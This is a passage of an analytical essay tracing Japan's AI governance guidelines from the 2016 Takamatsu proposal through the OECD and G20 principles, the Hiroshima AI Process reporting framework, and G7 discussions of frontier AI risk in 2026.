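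This defence is partly right. The 2017 comments on reward hacking and biased training data would have been hard to write as legal duties at the time, and the conference could update them without going to parliament. Wright's charge that the guidelines omit present harms is also too sweeping, since they cover discrimination. But his complaint about enforcement stands, and the deletion of the certification scheme strengthens it, because a voluntary check would not have required legislation. His evidence is about how committees wrote the principles, and settling the question would require evidence of whether companies built their systems differently afterwards.

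### From developers to users, and then to a law

Since AI systems can change after they leave the developer, the conference had always planned a second set of guidelines for people who use these systems. MIC's chronology dates the draft AI Utilization Principles to July 2018 and the finished AI Utilization Guidelines to August 2019. There were now ten principles, including new ones for fairness and data quality. Controllability was no longer a heading, and its closest equivalent was "proper utilization", which includes human intervention where appropriate.

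Business was also unhappy with this text. On 30 May 2019, a task force of Keidanren, Japan's largest business federation, complained that companies might think they had to satisfy every item on the list. It found the boundary between AI and ordinary information technology unclear, and asked MIC to replace the word "guidelines" in the title with something like "considerations". MIC kept the title. In *報告書2019（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方* ("Responses to the Main Comments on the Draft Report 2019"), it referred other respondents to a footnote explaining that nobody should apply the guidelines as literally as a statute.

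By then the Cabinet Office had taken over the subject. It set up a council in 2018, with some of the same members, and in March 2019 it published the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. Wright describes them as essentially a merger of MIC's two texts, the second of which was still a draft. The seven principles cover human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and, as a single principle, fairness, accountability and transparency. Kozuka had wondered whether MIC's idea of a Wisdom Network Society would be kept after the change, but the council built its principles around the Cabinet's own Society 5.0 instead.

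A council member told Wright that the group had discussed including in the Social Principles a "uniquely Japanese" principle based on Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war. It would have prohibited the military development or use of AI. Most members hesitated to put something so political into an official document, and the council dropped it so that other countries, including the United States and China, could accept the principles. This account comes from a single anonymous member. Japan later dealt with military AI separately and without a ban. In June 2025, the Ministry of Defense (2025) issued guidelines meant to ensure appropriate human involvement in developing equipment such as combat-support drones. The Japan Times noted as a weakness that the ministry's own officials do the screening.

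For civilian AI, the spread of generative systems such as ChatGPT prompted the government to consolidate its guidelines. In April 2024 MIC and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which had once competed over AI, jointly issued the AI Guidelines for Business. According to their summary, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024) ("Outline of the AI Guidelines for Business, Version 1.0"), these merged and updated three earlier texts: MIC's guidelines of 2017 and 2019, and METI's 2022 guidelines on putting AI principles into practice. The ministries' timeline of the document's history begins with the Takamatsu meeting and lists the 2017 text as "AI R&D Guidelines", without the word "draft".

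Public interest had grown as well. The consultation on the business guidelines in January and February 2024 drew 441 comments from 47 organisations and 3,506 from individuals. The ministries promised regular updates, and the appendix to version 1.1 is dated 28 March 2025.

Two months later Japan's parliament passed its first general law on AI, usually called the AI Promotion Act. The Act mainly commits the government to promoting the technology, but also directs it to look into cases where AI harms people's rights and to issue guidelines on proper development and use. AI guidance therefore now has a basis in law, which the 2017 guidelines never had. The guidance remains voluntary, and the Act does not fine companies for developing or using AI badly.

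The draft of the new guidelines, which the Cabinet Office released for comment in December 2025, took a similar approach to the 2017 guidelines. It set no single definition or absolute standard of proper conduct, and left each organisation to act on its own initiative according to the AI it handled and its role in society. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group headed by Hiroshi Mikitani, the founder of the online retailer Rakuten, welcomed the voluntary approach in its comments of 11 December. But it complained that the government had allowed only about a week for replies, too little to hear from industry properly, and asked for a month. The first consultation on the 2017 guidelines had lasted five weeks. The government adopted the new guidelines before the end of December.

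## From Takamatsu to the OECD, the G20 and the Hiroshima AI Process

The OECD's digital economy ministers met in Cancún from 21 to 23 June 2016, less than two months after Takamatsu. Japan wanted the OECD to work on AI principles, but the ministers did not ask it to write any, and almost two years passed before the OECD set up a group to draft them. In the meantime, Japan kept raising the subject in both the G7 and the OECD.

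G7 officials reviewed the Takamatsu action plan in December 2016. As holder of the 2016 G7 presidency, Japan wrote up the results in the *Follow up Report of the Charter and the Joint Declaration*, which it must have finished some months later, since it mentions the Tokyo forum of March 2017. The report tentatively suggests that the G7 "could lead discussions in 2017" on AI networking and deepen its work on principles, now for using AI as well as developing it. Only "Japan and some G7 members" were planning to promote discussion of development principles, together with the OECD and similar bodies. The section on future efforts lists the study of principles under "Japan's Priorities for 2017".

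The G7 ministers met in Turin in September 2017, under Italy's presidency. *Towards AI Network Society*, by the MIC official Tsuchiya (2018), reproduces the relevant passages from that meeting. The ministers shared a vision of "human-centric" AI that drives innovation and growth. In an annex, they referred to "the debate initiated by the 2016 G7 ICT Ministerial in Takamatsu", cited the work of MIC's expert conference as an example of what had followed, and recognised a need for more discussion. Because all the G7 governments accepted this wording, it is better evidence of Takamatsu's influence than Japan's own accounts. But the ministers credited Takamatsu only with starting a debate, and in these passages they did not endorse the nine draft principles Japan had published two months earlier.

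The OECD and MIC held a conference on AI policy in Paris on 26 and 27 October 2017. In June 2018, at Charlevoix in Canada, the G7's leaders adopted a Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence with twelve commitments. A few cover topics on Japan's list, such as safety, transparency and privacy, but more concern investment, retraining, small firms and open markets. The leaders also promised "technologically neutral" approaches, much as the ministers had in Takamatsu.

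### The OECD and G20 principles

The OECD had begun drafting by then. Its committee on digital economy policy set up an expert group in May 2018 with more than fifty members from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, including some from Japan. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, and the OECD Council adopted the resulting Recommendation on 22 May 2019. Drafting started two years after Japan asked for it and took about a year, as long as the cryptography guidelines that MIC officials cited as a precedent.

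Japan's handout was only for developers, but the Recommendation contains five principles for "AI actors", which means everyone with an active role in an AI system's life cycle, including the organisations that deploy and operate it.

| Japan's handout, 2016 | OECD AI Principles, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability |
| Security; safety | Robustness, security and safety |
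| Privacy; ethics (dignity and autonomy) | Part of "human-centred values and fairness" |
| Accountability | Accountability |
| Controllability | No heading; "capacity for human determination" is an example of a safeguard |
| User assistance | No heading |
| Nothing on fairness | Part of "human-centred values and fairness" |
| Nothing comparable | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |
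| No advice to governments | Five recommendations, on research, digital infrastructure, policy, skills and jobs, and international cooperation |

The OECD's AI principles cover most of the subjects in Japan's proposal, though the OECD often asks for more under the same heading. Under transparency, for example, it also says that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and that anyone the system harms should have enough information to challenge the result. User assistance was a separate principle in Japan's proposal but is not one in the OECD's.

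Of the subjects that concern risk, controllability was the least reflected in the OECD's original text. The OECD strengthened its wording in 2024, adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. MIC's experts had recommended much the same in their 2017 comments on stopping and repairing systems. But so many governments and companies had written about shutting down AI by 2024 that the similarity is not evidence that the OECD borrowed from them.

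In 2019 Japan held the presidency of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, none of them OECD members. The G20's trade and digital ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June, less than three weeks after the OECD Council's vote, and annexed the OECD's text to their statement as the G20 AI Principles. They supported the five principles but only took note of the recommendations to governments. The leaders welcomed the principles in Osaka later that month. Japan's role is easiest to see here, because the president has a large say in what the group discusses, but the wording it brought to the G20 was the OECD's.

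### How much did the OECD take from Japan?

Japanese writers often present the OECD text as a result of Takamatsu. Yoshinaga's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* (2025) says the eight principles "were reflected in the OECD AI principles", but the footnote leads only to MIC's own Utilization Guidelines of August 2019. The English version of MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2025) says Japan "led discussions" in the G7, G20 and OECD, starting with the Takamatsu proposal. *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* (2023), a policy paper from the University of Tokyo's Institute for Future Initiatives, says the 2016 draft "catalyzed international attention on the need for AI governance", but its footnote for that draft links to a different document, the 2017 guidelines. Such repetition adds little evidence, since much of the praise for the proposal comes from the ministry that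 made it.

The three committee members whom Wright interviewed for *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* are more useful witnesses. They all argued that Japan's texts had helped to set the international agenda and had influenced the OECD principles in particular. However, they had helped to write some of those texts, and they were talking about the documents of 2017 to 2019, not the handout. The OECD's expert group held its last meeting in February 2019. The Cabinet Office published its Social Principles in March, and MIC finished the Utilization Guidelines in August, three months after the OECD text came out. Only the 2017 guidelines, and any drafts of the later documents that the OECD's experts saw, could therefore have influenced the OECD principles.

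Japan also borrowed from abroad. Wright found from minutes that the Cabinet Office council had closely compared its wording with the European Commission's ethics guidelines. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the Social Principles as a response to issues surrounding the OECD's principles, which reverses the usual account.

One of Wright's interviewees said that MIC's experts had developed their principles by combining existing ones, including those of IEEE and the Future of Life Institute. But eight of the nine headings were already in the April 2016 handout, before IEEE released the first version of its *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016 and the institute published its Asilomar principles in January 2017. The interviewee may have meant the detailed comments of July 2017, for which the experts could have used both documents.

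These ideas predate Japan's 2016 proposal. The Future of Life Institute published a research agenda in January 2015 under the headings verification, validity, security and control. In 2011 a British research council, the EPSRC, issued five principles for robotics, covering safety, security, privacy, honesty about robots being machines, and legal responsibility. The OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines, which MIC used as a model, already included principles on openness, security and accountability, so where the handout and the 2019 Recommendation share a word, the OECD may have been using its own vocabulary. Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena counted 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in a 2019 survey, and most of them included transparency.

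Distinctive features of Japan's list would be better evidence of copying if they reappeared in the OECD's principles. The handout had at least three: user assistance as a separate principle, the focus on AI networks, and the restriction to developers. The OECD adopted none of them. It also did not use collaboration, the principle MIC's experts added in 2017, as a heading.

Japan more plausibly influenced the OECD's choice of subject. In April 2016 it asked for non-binding international principles modelled on the OECD's earlier guidelines, and three years later the OECD produced such a text. MIC had also helped organise the 2017 Paris conference. The OECD's own accounts are consistent with this influence. Its background note to the Recommendation traces its AI work to a technology forum in November 2016 and to the 2017 conference. *Artificial Intelligence in Society* (2019), an OECD book,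 mentions Takaichi's presentation in a survey of the G7's work on AI, but does not present the eight principles as a source for the drafters. The White House, the European Parliament and British MPs were all studying AI in 2016, so the OECD would probably have taken up the subject without Japan, though perhaps later.

### The Hiroshima AI Process

When Japan next held the G7 presidency, in 2023, widely used AI was no longer hypothetical. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, had become a political issue almost everywhere. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the leaders' summit in May. On 30 October the leaders issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems, and in December the G7 completed a policy framework around them. Within seven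 months Japan had secured a text that all the members accepted, which it had not managed in 2016.

The code's eleven actions are far more concrete than the handout. Developers should test a system before release, including by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make it fail or misbehave. After release, they should watch for misuse, publish the system's limitations, share information about incidents and protect the model from theft. They should also develop ways for people to identify AI-generated content. The risks they should consider include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and models that copy themselves or train other models. MIC's experts were already thinking about self-replication in 2017.

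As at Takamatsu, the texts were voluntary and mainly for developers, and Japan looked to the OECD to carry on the work. The CSIS paper offers a reason. Japan cannot set standards through the size of its AI industry, as the United States can, or through the weight of its regulation, as the EU can. It has therefore concentrated on getting other countries to agree on core principles that let their different rules work together. Wright notes that Japan also argued for non-binding rules at the Council of Europe.

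The 2016 proposal covered nearly all AI, on the theory that it would end up in networks, whereas the Hiroshima code covers the most advanced systems, whether or not they are connected to one another. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* describes the code as building on the OECD AI Principles, so any influence from the Takamatsu proposal came through a text that others had largely rewritten. Yoshinaga thinks something was lost in the process, and suggests reviving controllability as a principle now that AI systems are becoming more autonomous.

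The biggest advance on Japan's earlier work is that organisations now report to the OECD on their use of the code. According to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the G7, under Italy's presidency, asked the OECD to find ways of monitoring voluntary use of the code. The resulting *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* opened in February 2025. Organisations answer a standard set of questions on topics such as risk assessment and incident reporting, and the OECD publishes the replies. Nineteen organisations answered in April 2025, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* ("G7 Digital Ministers Issue Chair's Statement on Frontier AI Safety"), and the first round produced 25 reports in total.

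In its 2017 guidelines, MIC asked developers to explain how they dealt with each principle, but gave them no common form and no central place to publish. The OECD's framework provides both, so readers can now compare companies' answers to the same question. But the companies still report on their own practices, and the framework does not restore the outside certification that MIC's experts had dropped.

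In May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework, with simpler questions to attract smaller firms. It sorts organisations into those that develop models, those that build applications and those that deploy them, and asks each group mainly about its own role. A framework for developers of advanced AI has thus widened towards users, as MIC's guidelines did between 2017 and 2019. When it launched, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, a preparatory school and Preferred Networks, the company that had attacked MIC's definition of AI in 2018. Anthropic, Google and Meta were not on the list. By 2 October, 31 organisations had published reports. Seven were Japanese, the same number as in April 2025.

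Japan has had more success in recruiting governments. In May 2024 it launched a Friends Group for countries that support the Hiroshima process. Yoshinaga counted 58 member countries and regions by October 2025, and the group had 70 members, including the EU, by August 2026. CAIDP, a civil-society organisation that takes part in the process, reports on its *Hiroshima AI Process* page that the group announced an action plan in Tokyo in March 2026. Joining requires only support for the spirit of the process, so the membership is a better measure of Japan's diplomacy than of what AI companies do.

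### Evian and the work on frontier AI

G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, under France's presidency. In their declaration, they praised the Hiroshima process's revised reporting framework and called it a key platform for making different approaches to AI risk more consistent. They also planned talks on how to compare the methods that countries and companies use to assess risk.

The G7 leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June. On the last day Takaichi, now prime minister, attended a working lunch on AI with the heads of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Mistral. The Japanese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' summary, *Working Lunch on "Ensuring Safe, Rapid, and Efficient AI Adoption"* (2026), reports that she described Japan as having led international discussions through the Hiroshima process. She also mentioned the serious risks of frontier AI, meaning the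 most capable models, and plans to host an AI summit in Japan. In 2016 she had presented AI to the G7 as a subject for research and discussion. Ten years later she talked at least as much about investment and Japan's strengths in AI for factories and robots.

The G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), adopted the same day, does not mention the Hiroshima process. In its paragraph on frontier AI, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the risks and opportunities further, and asked the G7's cyber expert group to share more information. Neither request depends on general principles for AI developers.

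Access to the technology had also become a source of tension. In *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, Bitter (2026) recounts that on 12 June, three days before the summit, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds. The company shut them down worldwide without notice. Bitter argues that this strengthened the other members' wish to depend less on the United States, even as they agreed to cooperate on evaluating AI. At Takamatsu, no member could switch off a technology that the others relied on, and Japan's handout did not address this problem.

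Several initiatives followed in the months after Evian, but there was little agreement on their direction. Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (2026) reported that ministers of the G20, which had taken up the OECD principles in 2019, met in North Carolina in early September and urged countries to avoid regulation that would hinder innovation. Later that month, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had talked to his counterparts about creating an AI safety organisation, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). In October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 would hold tabletop exercises on AI risks, though EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) noted that officials had set no date.

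The digital ministers discussed the subject again online on 20 October. 春夏冬 reported that the French chair's statement named two groups of risks. The first was cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control. The second was misuse by people seeking to mount cyberattacks or develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. In 2016, MIC's experts had put loss of control in the last of their four stages. The ministers discussed what developers could do about such risks at every stage, including before release, and the chair listed the Hiroshima reporting framework among the existing work that governments could use.

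The chair's statement also raised the option of creating a high-level group to coordinate the G7's work on frontier AI, which is now split among its digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs channels. The ministers did not decide whether to create the group. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.
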